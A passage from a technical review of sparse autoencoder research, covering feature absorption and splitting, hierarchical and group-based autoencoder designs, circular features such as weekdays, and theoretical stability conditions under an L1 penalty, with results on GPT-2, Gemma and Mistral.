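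*Tree SAE* reassigns children during training, because a fixed tree would waste latents on parents that need no children. It defines a parent's capacity as the total loss on all inputs where that parent fires. It then assigns children one at a time, each to the parent that would have the most capacity per child after receiving it. With capacities of 90 and 40 and three children to place, the first parent gets two children and the second gets one. Only dead latents move to new parents. In a test with four layers, reassignment brought the share of dead latents close to zero, while without it one layer had 8 per cent. The paper nevertheless lists a high number of dead latents as a limitation.

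On GPT-2 small, the trees matched Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption and splitting and reconstructed activations better. They did slightly worse on composition, measured by how similar the latents' directions were. They also contained many more pairs that passed both tests for a parent and child, though some assigned pairs still failed the reconstruction condition. The design partly accounts for the high pass rate, since the gate enforces coverage and the loss encourages the other condition. The absorption and reconstruction results are stronger evidence because the design doesn't guarantee them.

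A tree also represents overlapping concepts poorly, because each latent can have only one parent. If a "blue triangle" latent goes under "blue", the tree doesn't record its link to "triangle".

### Changing only the loss

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the flat autoencoder and add one penalty to its loss. They argue that splitting and absorption arise because L1 and TopK are applied to each input separately, so nothing discourages the autoencoder from using different latents for the same concept on different inputs. Their method, cross-sample consistency regularization, computes this penalty from each latent's activations over a whole batch.

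For each latent, the penalty uses the square root of the sum of its squared activations. Suppose a concept occurs at strength 1 on 25 inputs. A single latent that covers all of them gives √25, or 5. If one latent covers 20 of the inputs and another covers the remaining 5, they give √20 and √5, which add up to about 6.7. The L1 penalty is 25 in both cases, so it doesn't discourage the split.

Applied to every pair, such a penalty would push unrelated latents to merge. Jin and colleagues therefore compare each latent i only with the latent j whose direction is most similar to its own. If ρ is their cosine similarity, or zero when the similarity is negative, the penalty is the average over all latents of

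ρ² × (length for i + length for j)

For absorption, let α be the share of the parent's part that the child latent has taken over on inputs with the child. Let A be the sum of the parent's squared activations on inputs without the child, and B the sum of the squared strengths of the child's own part. Jin and colleagues show that the two lengths together grow with α when

α ≥ 1/(√(A/B) + 1)

In a batch of 100 inputs with 5 labradors and 20 dogs of other breeds, A is 20 and B is 5, so the threshold is one third.

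| Share absorbed (α) | L1 cost | Sum of the two lengths | Sum times ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 7.24 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 28.6 | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 7.63 | 3.82 |

Below the threshold, the sum of the lengths falls as absorption increases, and it is lowest at one third instead of zero. In the example, the factor ρ² makes up for this. It is zero when the two directions are perpendicular and grows as the child latent takes on more of the parent's direction. The theoretical guarantee covers only the lengths, so it doesn't by itself explain why the penalty would remove slight absorption.

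In trained autoencoders, the condition held for 88.1 per cent of 4,555 pairs with absorption. The median ratio of A to B was about 82, which puts the threshold near 0.10. Most exceptions had very little absorption.

Jin and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and averaged the results of five runs. The comparison includes OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalizes similar directions, much as Till had proposed. An output score of 1 in the table would mean that the reconstruction left the model's predictions unchanged.

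| Method | Absorption | Average similarity to nearest latent | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

C2R reduced absorption by about two-thirds with no loss in the output score, so reducing absorption doesn't require a new architecture. Matryoshka training is further evidence of this, because it also leaves a flat list of latents. Unlike these methods, Muchane and colleagues' design and *Tree SAE* record which latents belong together.

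Matryoshka had less absorption than C2R in the table, contrary to the claim by Jin and colleagues that C2R has the least. It also had less in four of five further comparisons that varied the model, layer or training text. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where all the methods had absorption below 0.01. Jin and colleagues object that Matryoshka sacrifices reconstruction, but the difference in output score is small, and the two methods scored the same at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B.

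C2R's lead over OrtSAE on absorption is also uncertain, because their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. Much of the gain may come from pushing similar directions apart, with or without the comparison across inputs. C2R's low similarity between latents is weak evidence of cleaner concepts, because training directly penalises that similarity.

Two intervention tests give more independent support. One measures how well removing selected latents eliminates a misleading correlation that a classifier has learned. C2R scored 0.105, compared with 0.035 for batch TopK and 0.117 for Matryoshka. The other measures whether removing latents affects one concept without disturbing others. C2R scored 0.023, compared with 0.005 for batch TopK and 0.037 for Matryoshka. These figures all come from the group that designed C2R, and independent comparisons on data with a known hierarchy provide a stricter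 test.

Doubling the strength of C2R's penalty from the chosen value lowered absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 in a single run, but it also lowered the output score from 0.963 to 0.952. Jin and colleagues warn that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. If networks give similar features similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues suggested, the penalty would push apart latents that were already correct. More than 99 per cent of C2R's latents remained in use, but a latent can stay active after the penalty has moved it away from the feature it represented.

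## Splitting when a feature needs several dimensions, 2024 to 2026

Most of the redesigned autoencoders still treat a feature as a single direction that varies only in strength, but some features seem to need two or more dimensions. Each latent can represent only one direction, so an autoencoder may split such a feature among many latents even when the feature has no hierarchy.

### Circles for days and months

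In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates breaks it into simpler features. A feature can be broken up if its parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude might for place names, or if they never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circular feature can't be broken up in either way, because its two coordinates constrain each other and both are usually nonzero.

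To look for features that need several dimensions, Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions in autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They reconstructed activations from one group at a time and plotted the results in two dimensions. In GPT-2 small, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. They found few other examples they could interpret, and they don't know why.

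A model may not use a circle found in its activations, so the researchers tested models on questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. The researchers then took the activation at the word for the starting day, changed its position on the circle to that of another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this had almost as much effect on the answer as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day. GPT-2 answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

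The intervention also worked in the plane defined by the group of Mistral latents. At layer 8, this plane was slightly less effective than one fitted directly to the activations. When the researchers tried the same two planes separately at layer 6, the latents' plane still worked, but the fitted plane had almost no effect. The autoencoder had therefore found the model's plane, but no single latent represented it.

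Engels and colleagues suggest why a dictionary would have a group of latents for one plane. Two directions are enough to reconstruct every point, but most points then need both latents to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. With many directions in the plane, the autoencoder can use one latent at a time.

### How many latents a circle needs

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how quickly the number of directions must grow. Suppose a feature has d dimensions and its vector has length t. The autoencoder may use at most k latents for it on any one input, and it must rebuild every value of the feature to within an error ε. If k is at least d, then d directions do this perfectly. If k is smaller than d, the number of directions N must satisfy

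N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the error. However large the dictionary, some smaller error will require a larger one.

The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the points on the sphere of radius t within ε of that subspace form a band whose share of the sphere's area is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d − k). A dictionary of N directions gives at most kNᵏ such bands, and together they must cover all the feature's values. So Nᵏ must be at least proportional to (t/ε)^(d − k), and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

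For a circle, d is 2. With one active latent, the exponent is 1, so an error ten times smaller takes about ten times as many directions. If activations can be negative, each direction covers a whole line through the centre. With N evenly spaced lines, every point on the circle is within 90/N degrees of a line, so the largest error is t × sin(90°/N). Keeping this below 10 per cent of t takes 16 directions, and keeping it below 1 per cent takes 158. Latents in most autoencoders can't be negative, so each covers only half a line, and the numbers rise to 32 and 315.

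If activations can be negative, two latents with perpendicular directions can reconstruct every point in a plane exactly. If activations can't be negative, four latents can do the same, using two pairs of opposite directions. A ReLU encoder can compute the right activations in a single pass, with at most two above zero for any point.

Having too few active latents increases the number of latents needed much more when a feature has more dimensions. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, the exponent is 5, so making the error ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100,000. With three active latents, the exponent falls to 1, and with six, the feature needs only six signed directions.

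In this theorem, k is the number of latents available for one feature, which can be much larger than 1 in practice. An autoencoder with 64 active latents per token can easily use two of them to represent a circle. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the theorem to activations that contain noise and several features at once, but k is then the total number of active latents, so the extension applies only if that total is smaller than the dimension of a single feature.

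They tested what happens near that limit on artificial data, building each activation from four features of between 1 and 16 dimensions. They then counted how many TopK latents supplied 90 per cent of the contribution to each feature's subspace. With 64 active latents, a 16-dimensional feature took 31.8 latents on average. Features of other sizes also took about two latents per dimension, as they would if a pair of opposed latents covered each dimension. With 32 active latents, the average for 16-dimensional features jumped to 646.8, and the share of their variance explained by the reconstruction fell from 92.6 to 47.1 per cent. Four-dimensional features still took about 8 latents. In this experiment, severe splitting began only when active latents ran short, and it affected only the largest features.

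### Seven days or a continuous circle

The theorem also assumes that the feature takes every value in some patch of the sphere, as a feature that varies continuously around a circle does. If the model uses only seven points on the weekday circle, the assumption fails, and seven latents can reconstruct every point exactly with one active at a time.

Engels and colleagues noticed that their weekday circles were empty between neighbouring days. They tried to fill the gaps in Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The "very early" phrases moved the activation towards the previous day and the "very late" phrases moved it towards the next, which suggested that the circle might represent continuous time.

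Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt this explanation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved it about as far as phrases about time. When they pushed the activation halfway towards the next day, the hour the model predicted for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

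Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle at a steady speed in an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In earlier work, steering near the last layer had changed the output smoothly, but they argue that this is because the model has little computation left to do there. Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved the activation towards the centre, along the line for one of the two days, rather than filling the gaps between days on the circle.

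The weekday activations therefore look more like seven lines spreading out from a centre than like a continuous ring. Dividing weekdays among seven latents, one along each line, would match the model's own representation. The evidence is limited because researchers don't fully understand why a model responds less to small changes in some regions than in others. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

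Age is a better candidate for the covering theorem. Dalili and Mahdavi found a curve for age in Mistral 7B, and moving an activation along it made "senior" more likely relative to "child". But nobody has tested whether the space between the measured points on that curve has meaning in the model.

### Extra directions under an L1 penalty

Dalili and Mahdavi's second result, for the L1 penalty, addresses which dictionary training favors when several would work, a question the covering theorem leaves open. They start from a dictionary that has one direction for each of the feature's dimensions, all perpendicular to each other, so it can already reconstruct the feature exactly. They prove that adding any other direction from the feature's subspace lowers the average loss, provided the penalty isn't too strong.

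The L1 penalty falls for the same reason as with the "blue triangle" latent. A point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1 needs an activation of 0.71 from each of two perpendicular latents, for an L1 penalty of 1.41. With a single latent that points straight at it, the penalty is only 1. The table gives the average penalty around the whole circle when activations can be negative and the reconstruction is exact.

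| Evenly spaced directions | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.003 |

The L1 penalty can never fall below 1. Going from two directions to four achieves most of the possible reduction, and each later doubling reduces the penalty by roughly a quarter as much as the one before. So the penalty always favours adding another direction, but soon only by a tiny amount.

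The proof covers only the L1 penalty. Under TopK, an extra direction has no benefit as long as the limit on active latents leaves room for two on the circle. When it doesn't, a latent that represents a point on the circle by itself lets another feature use the second active latent. The results on artificial data with 32 active latents may show this effect, but Dalili and Mahdavi don't claim that TopK training must produce a split dictionary.

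The proof also assumes the best possible activations for each input, which a single-pass encoder may not be able to produce. The encoder comes close enough on a simple circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ordinary ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As they added latents, each one fired on a smaller arc, a pattern they call tiling. The loss kept falling and levelled off only after dozens of latents.

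### When curved features use up a wide dictionary

Michaud and colleagues worry that tiling a manifold, a smooth shape such as a curve or the surface of a sphere, could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. They ask how an autoencoder would best divide its latents between common manifolds and rare single directions. Their model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces, but they acknowledge that absorption violates these assumptions.

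If every feature is a single direction, the best allocation assigns each latent to the most common feature that doesn't have one yet, so a dictionary of N latents finds N features. This agrees with what Templeton and colleagues saw in Claude 3 Sonnet, where more frequent concepts were more likely to have a latent.

With manifolds, the answer depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1 + α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. A large α means that rare features are very rare, and a small β means that a manifold keeps rewarding extra latents. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found still grows in proportion to the dictionary's width. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

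N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 0.75, so a dictionary 10,000 times as wide finds only 1,000 times as many features. A single manifold can greatly reduce the number of features found if it is common enough. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with β far below α and all the others were single directions. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

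A circle is unlikely to cause this problem. In the table above, the loss in excess of 1 falls about fourfold each time the number of latents doubles, so β is about 2. Feature frequencies would have to fall faster than 1/i³ for a circle to cause the problem, and Michaud and colleagues describe the frequencies of concepts as roughly Zipfian, or close to 1/i. Manifolds with more dimensions are a greater risk, because covering them more finely takes more latents. In Michaud and colleagues' tests on artificial shapes, the loss levelled off quickly for some shapes but only after many thousands of latents for others.

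Michaud and colleagues couldn't tell whether real autoencoders are in the harmful regime, because they didn't know the true frequencies of features or the shapes of real manifolds. In the toy result they regard as perhaps their most important, the autoencoders stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent needs a fixed offset to stay at zero outside its arc, and the right offset depends on the distance.

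The weekday representations do vary in distance from the centre. Engels and colleagues describe their overall shape as more like a cone than a circle, and in the main test by Gupta and colleagues, uncertainty about the day shortened the distance by 21 to 27 per cent. The distance varies much less than in the toy data, so these results don't settle whether real autoencoders tile.

### How trained autoencoders represent curves

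*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and is active on every point. In shattering, different parts of the manifold use almost entirely different latents. Dilution lies in between: many overlapping latents are active at once, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

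A dictionary can provably capture a multidimensional feature if it contains a group of directions that spans the feature's subspace, its reconstruction is accurate, and no two of its directions are too similar. For a subspace of k dimensions, every cosine similarity must be below 1/(2k − 1), or one third for a circle. In a circle tiled with 16 evenly spaced lines, neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.98. The theorem therefore applies to dictionaries that haven't tiled the manifold, and it assumes an idealized procedure for choosing activations instead of the trained encoder.

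In experiments on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes, TopK autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents per input. Fewer active latents led to shattering and more led to dilution. Raising L0, the number of active latents, therefore doesn't fully prevent splitting, because it can spread a feature across redundant latents.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder, including TopK and Matryoshka, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with 64 to 256 active latents. They tested how well small groups of latents could reconstruct known curves, such as those for temperature, colour and age. Accuracy kept improving until the number of latents in a group was well above the number of dimensions in the curve's subspace, which they interpret as dilution. Some of the excess is unavoidable where activations can't be negative, because reconstructing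 a circle around zero exactly then takes at least three latents instead of two.

The latents for years split a curve in a different way. Most of the autoencoders had some latents for a year's last digit, each firing once every ten years, and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues count this as tiling, but a latent for years ending in 7 responds at many separate places on the curve. This looks more like a combination of two simpler concepts, last digit and decade, much as colour and shape together describe a blue triangle.

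Studying the whole curve requires finding its latents first. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but this can miss latents that span a plane together, because their directions can be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model from statistical physics to estimate how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or separately, after accounting for how often each fires. On nine latents for colours, days and temperature, this measure grouped the latents correctly and directional similarity didn't. It also revealed a curve that Bhalla and colleagues hadn't known about, for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They still consider the method unreliable when latents respond to several things.

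They suggest that tiling also explains some of the disagreement between training runs, because many tilings describe a curve equally well. This fits the artificial experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which the features that failed to reappear were those that shared a plane.

### Groups of latents that switch on together

Dalili and Mahdavi propose using groups of latents as the basic unit. In their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, or SASA, each group has several directions and produces a positive or negative number for each. The autoencoder measures a group's strength by the length of the vector these numbers form, keeps the strongest groups on each input and sets the rest to zero. Sparsity is counted by group, so using two directions within an active group counts the same as using one, which removes the incentive to add directions. A further penalty encourages each group to use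 no more dimensions than necessary.

If a single feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere, the solution with the lowest loss provably always puts the whole feature in one group. The proof doesn't cover activations that contain several features.

They compared SASA with other designs on GPT-2 small, using 24,576 directions and 120 active numbers per token. SASA divided its directions into 4,096 groups of six and kept 20 active. Besides the first-letter test, they measured absorption on ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and animals. The prediction score in the table is 100 per cent if replacing activations with their reconstructions leaves the model's prediction error unchanged. The description score measures how well a description in words predicts when a latent or group fires.

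| Method | Prediction score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| Batch TopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

SASA roughly halved absorption on both tests compared with the best alternative. Its reconstructions preserved slightly less prediction performance than batch TopK's. SASA fell 1.3 points short of a perfect score and batch TopK fell 0.3 points short, so SASA lost about four times as much.

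The ranking of methods on the first-letter test varies with the set-up. With 60 active numbers instead of 120, batch TopK had slightly less absorption than SASA, at 9.1 per cent compared with 10.7. Matryoshka did worst in the table, although it had strongly reduced absorption in the experiments on Gemma-2-2B by Bussmann and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues.

SASA's advantage on concept families was more consistent, but the test favours SASA because it treats a whole group as one unit. A group with six directions can respond to a concept in more ways than a single latent can. A fairer test gave every method up to six directions to identify which member of a family was present, such as which weekday. SASA was right 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent for batch TopK, the next best method.

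Interventions on Mistral 7B suggest that the model uses the subspaces these groups span. Dalili and Mahdavi used prompts in which a sentence mentions a month and is then repeated up to that word. Removing the month group's subspace from the representation of the earlier mention lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

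A group can also be too broad. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. In a test on artificial data with groups of ten directions, groups matched to one-dimensional features used 4.2 dimensions on average, despite the penalty on unnecessary dimensions. Such a group can hold several features, and the method doesn't provide meaningful axes for telling them apart.

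## Why a parent and child cannot both be stable under an L1 penalty, 2026

Dorrell derives conditions that any dictionary minimizing the training loss must satisfy, without assuming anything about how the data arose. Most theorems about when a method recovers the true features do make such an assumption, for example that each activation is a sum of independent features that are rarely present. A language model's activations are unlikely to fit such a simple description. Dorrell's conditions relate the latents' directions to the inputs on which they fire. Separate latents for a parent and its child always violate one of these conditions, unless both latents point in the same direction.

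This result goes further than the earlier proof that absorption lowers the loss, which Shi and colleagues note covers only one family of solutions. It also doesn't depend on how strong the two features are or on the angle between their directions.

### Trading activity between two latents

The loss is the usual squared error plus an L1 penalty, with directions of length one and activations that can't be negative. The activations on each input are the values that minimize the loss, rather than the output of an encoder, so the analysis describes an ideal that a trained autoencoder only approximates.

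At a minimum of the loss, no small change to the dictionary and the activations can lower it. One such change shifts some of the work from one latent to another. Suppose a dictionary has a "blue" latent with activation z_b and direction w_b, and a "triangle" latent with activation z_t and direction w_t. Subtract a small multiple εz_t from the "blue" activation on every input, and add εw_b to the "triangle" direction. The reconstruction stays the same, because the two changes cancel:

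(z_b − εz_t)w_b + z_t(w_t + εw_b) = z_b w_b + z_t w_t

Only the penalty changes. Let m_t be the average of z_t over all inputs, and let cos θ be the cosine similarity of the two directions. The average "blue" activation falls by εm_t. The "triangle" direction becomes longer by about ε cos θ, and scaling it back to length one raises the average "triangle" activation by εm_t cos θ. The penalty therefore falls by εm_t(1 − cos θ) times the penalty weight.

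The obstacle is a triangle that isn't blue. There z_b is zero, so subtracting εz_t would make it negative. To avoid this, one can raise the "blue" activation by a constant on every input and remove the same constant from the reconstruction through the bias. If M_t is the highest value that z_t reaches while "blue" is off, the constant has to be εM_t, and the penalty rises by that amount. The trade therefore lowers the loss unless

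1 − cos θ ≤ M_t/m_t

So "triangle" must at some point reach a minimum activation while "blue" is off. That minimum is its overall average if the two directions are perpendicular, twice that average if they are opposite, and much less if they are similar. The same must hold with the two latents swapped.

If blue and triangle are independent and each is present at strength 1 on 20 per cent of inputs, the ratio M_t/m_t is 1/0.2, or 5, so the pair passes at any angle. Even strongly correlated features can pass, as long as each sometimes occurs without the other.

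The reverse trade, which adds εz_t to the "blue" activation, gives a lower bound on 1 − cos θ. This bound matters only if the two latents are never off at the same time, in which case latents with very similar directions are unstable. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on artificial data at a range of angles, and the latents mixed the two features only where these bounds predicted they would.

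### The condition for a whole dictionary

A latent can trade with many others at once, so the general condition has to cover every mixture of trades. It uses each latent's activity after centring and rescaling, which for latent j means z_j/m_j − 1. This number is −1 whenever the latent is off, and it averages zero over the data. For every latent d, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

−(cos θ_d1, cos θ_d2, …) ∈ convex hull of {(z₁/m₁ − 1, z₂/m₂ − 1, …) : z_d = 0}

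The left side lists the negated cosine similarities between d's direction and those of the other latents. The right side has one point for each input on which d is off, recording how active the other latents are on that input. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For points on a line, it is the stretch from the lowest to the highest, and for points in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

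Gribonval and Schnass published a condition of this kind in 2010, for dictionaries whose directions form a basis and so can't outnumber the dimensions. The new version allows more directions than dimensions and requires activations to be zero or positive, as in a sparse autoencoder.

### Why "dog" and "labrador" fail

Suppose again that 5 per cent of inputs contain a labrador and 20 per cent contain another dog. When the "dog" latent is off, the input contains no dog, so the "labrador" latent is off too and its rescaled activity is −1. All such inputs give the same point, so their hull is that point and the condition becomes −cos θ = −1. The two directions would have to be identical, and the dictionary would then no longer distinguish labradors from dogs.

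Every labrador is a dog, so subtracting a little of the "labrador" activation from the "dog" activation never makes the latter negative. This lowers the L1 penalty without worsening the reconstruction, which is how absorption begins.

The table compares the two-latent dictionaries before and after full absorption, for perpendicular features of strength 1. A pair is stable against the trade if the third column is at least as large as the fourth.

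| Dictionary | Latent that is off | Other latent's peak ÷ its average | Required: 1 − cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | "dog" | 0 | 1 |
| Separate | "labrador" | 4 | 1 |
| Full absorption | "dog" | 20 | 0.29 |
| Full absorption | "labrador" | 5 | 0.29 |

After absorption, the "dog" latent fires only on dogs that the narrower latent doesn't cover, so the two latents are mutually exclusive. Feature splitting can also produce mutually exclusive latents. If each breed has its own latent and no latent covers dogs in general, at most one of them fires on any dog. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". On this account, splitting and absorption needn't mean that the network lacks a hierarchy, since the loss would break up a hierarchy even if the network represented it perfectly.

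Mutually exclusive latents are not always stable. Let q_j be the share of inputs on which latent j is active. If each latent has a fixed strength and some inputs activate none of the latents, the exact requirement for each latent k is that the sum of

q_j(1 − cos θ_kj)

over all the other latents is at most 1. Breeds of dog meet it easily. If they make up 25 per cent of inputs and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because all of them contain the "dog" direction, the sum is below 0.125. Opposite directions can break the requirement. With three exclusive topics that each cover 30 per cent of inputs, two of which point directly away from the third, the sum for that third topic is 1.2.

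Perpendicular directions are also unstable if every input activates exactly one of the latents, as with the three colours in the earlier example. With the bias at zero, each colour needs an activation of 1. Moving the bias to the average of the three colours leaves each of them only 0.82 away, so three latents pointing outwards from there reconstruct the colours equally well with a lower L1 penalty. The paper's main text presents exclusive latents as stable at every angle, but these exceptions, which come from its appendix, qualify that claim.

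The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. In one of the toy runs by Chanin and colleagues, the child occurred without the parent in 5 per cent of its appearances. Separate latents would pass the pair test here, because the child latent reaches far above its average while the parent is off. Yet a strong enough penalty still switched the parent latent off whenever both features were present. The pair test is based on a change that subtracts the same multiple of the child's activity everywhere. A different change weakens the parent latent only where both features are present, which lowers the penalty on 95 per cent of the child's appearances and introduces error only on the 5 per cent where the child is alone.

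### What a dictionary can leave out

A dictionary with fewer latents than the data has features cannot fully reconstruct every activation, and Dorrell also derives a rule for the residual, the part it misses. On every input where a latent fires, the reconstruction must fall short along that latent's direction by exactly λ. Where the latent is off, the shortfall can be at most λ, because otherwise turning the latent on would lower the loss. The paper writes the penalty weight as 2λ, so the weight of 0.1 in the Arabic example corresponds to λ = 0.05, which is how far the Arabic latent fell short when it dropped from 2 to 1.95.

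Now suppose that the residual consists of one missing feature with direction u, strength s and variance σ². A necessary condition for leaving it out is that, for every latent d,

−cos(w_d, u) ∈ λ × convex hull of {(s − average of s)/σ² : z_d = 0}

A larger λ stretches the hull, so a harsher penalty lets the dictionary leave out more.

For a feature that is independent of latent d and present at strength 1 on 1 per cent of inputs, λ = 0.05 allows any negative cosine similarity and any positive one up to about 0.05. A rare feature can therefore remain missing from the dictionary if it doesn't point noticeably towards any existing latent. But if the dictionary has a "dog" latent and the missing feature is "labrador", the hull shrinks to a point again, because there are no labradors while "dog" is off. Only a cosine similarity of 0.053 passes, so a "dog" latent perpendicular to the labrador direction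 fails.

A narrow dictionary therefore ends up with the same tilted "dog" latent that feature hedging produces in a short Matryoshka prefix. In a wider dictionary, the latent's direction can be clean, but the latent no longer fires fully on labradors, so no width gives both properties under this loss.

### Where splitting stops

The conditions so far assume a fixed number of latents. If the dictionary has a spare latent, stability also requires that no input have a residual longer than λ. A blue triangle reconstructed from separate "blue" and "triangle" latents violates this condition, because it falls short by 0.05 along each of two perpendicular directions, leaving a residual of length 0.071. Using the spare latent for blue triangles would therefore lower the loss. It would not lower the loss for an input that needs only one latent, where the residual is exactly 0.05.

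This explains why autoencoders in the earlier toy runs combined a parent and child whether or not they had spare latents, but combined independent features only when they had latents to spare. A parent and child fail the condition for existing latents, while independent features such as blue and triangle fail only the condition for new latents.

With enough latents, the best solution needs at most one active latent per input, which is the limiting case of Till's argument about combinations. One latent can represent all the inputs on a ray (a half-line starting at the bias b), because they differ only in their distance from b, which the latent's activation can encode. Inputs within λ of b need no latent, so the narrowest dictionary with the lowest possible loss has one latent for each ray that contains data farther than λ from b.

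When λ is very small, b sits at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. If one latent points straight from b to an input, its activation is the distance between them, so the total penalty is lowest at this point.

In the dog example, 75 per cent of inputs contain no dog and lie at zero, so zero is the median. All the other inputs lie on two rays, one along the dog direction and one along dog + labrador. The two latents of full absorption reach the lowest loss, so widening the dictionary further gains nothing and splitting stops. If the labrador component varied in strength relative to the dog component, each ratio would lie on its own ray and splitting would continue. It would also continue for a curved feature such as a continuous circle around b, which has infinitely many rays. Weekdays need only seven rays if Gupta and colleagues are right that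 each day lies on its own spoke.

A property that varies along a single line has at most two rays. If more than half of the inputs have its lowest value, one latent is enough. Otherwise the median lies further inside the data, and the best dictionary uses two latents with opposite directions. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with ten latents on data of this kind, it used only two. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, had found such opposite pairs in autoencoders for Gemma 2, among latents that fire on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. In these cases, two latents share one feature because activations can't be negative, and the pairs disappeared when that restriction was removed.

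Whether splitting ends in practice depends on how many rays real activations occupy. In the abstract listed for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Dorrell emphasizes cases where larger dictionaries stop splitting, while the full paper says that almost all data structures seem to lead to extreme splitting. The two statements are compatible. A language model's activations mix many properties in varying strengths, so nearly every token probably has its own ray. Splitting would then stop only near one latent per token, far more latents than Bricken and colleagues used. The paper calls this limit mostly a mathematical curiosity.

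With enough latents, the problem becomes convex when rewritten in terms of how similar the codes of different inputs are, so it has no local minimum worse than the best solution. The proof in the appendix shows that N(N + 1)/2 latents are enough for N inputs. The local minima that Paulo and Belrose blame for the disagreement between training runs therefore result from limited width, at least for this idealized loss.

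### A test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the pair condition on a public autoencoder with 24,576 latents and an L1 penalty, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The test used 65,024 tokens from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages on which the autoencoder had trained. About 4,000 latents fired on more than 0.5 per cent of the tokens, and all 7.1 million pairs of them satisfied the condition in both directions. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 per cent brought in 8,800 latents, and Dorrell again found no violations.

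This agrees with the theory, but the condition is very easy to meet. It uses the highest activation that the child latent reaches while the parent is off, so the result can depend on a single token. If a latent fires on 0.5 per cent of tokens, its average activation over all tokens is about 0.5 per cent of its usual strength when it fires. When the two latents' directions are perpendicular, the child passes if it fires even once at that level without the parent. Latents that almost never fire without a parent, such as those in *Tree SAE*, can therefore pass. The test rules out strict hierarchies among these latents, but not near-hierarchies.

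It can fail, however, as data from outside the training distribution show. When the same autoencoder received activations from other layers of GPT-2, strict hierarchies appeared:

| Layer supplying the activations | Violating pairs |
|---|---|
| 4 | 146 |
| 6 | 22 |
| 7 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0 |
| 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 |

Eighteen of the 22 violations at layer 6 share one parent latent. At layer 8, this latent fires on between 6 and 38 per cent of the first 40 tokens in a passage, depending on their position. At layer 6, it fires on all 40, so other latents that fire only near the start of a passage become its children by accident.

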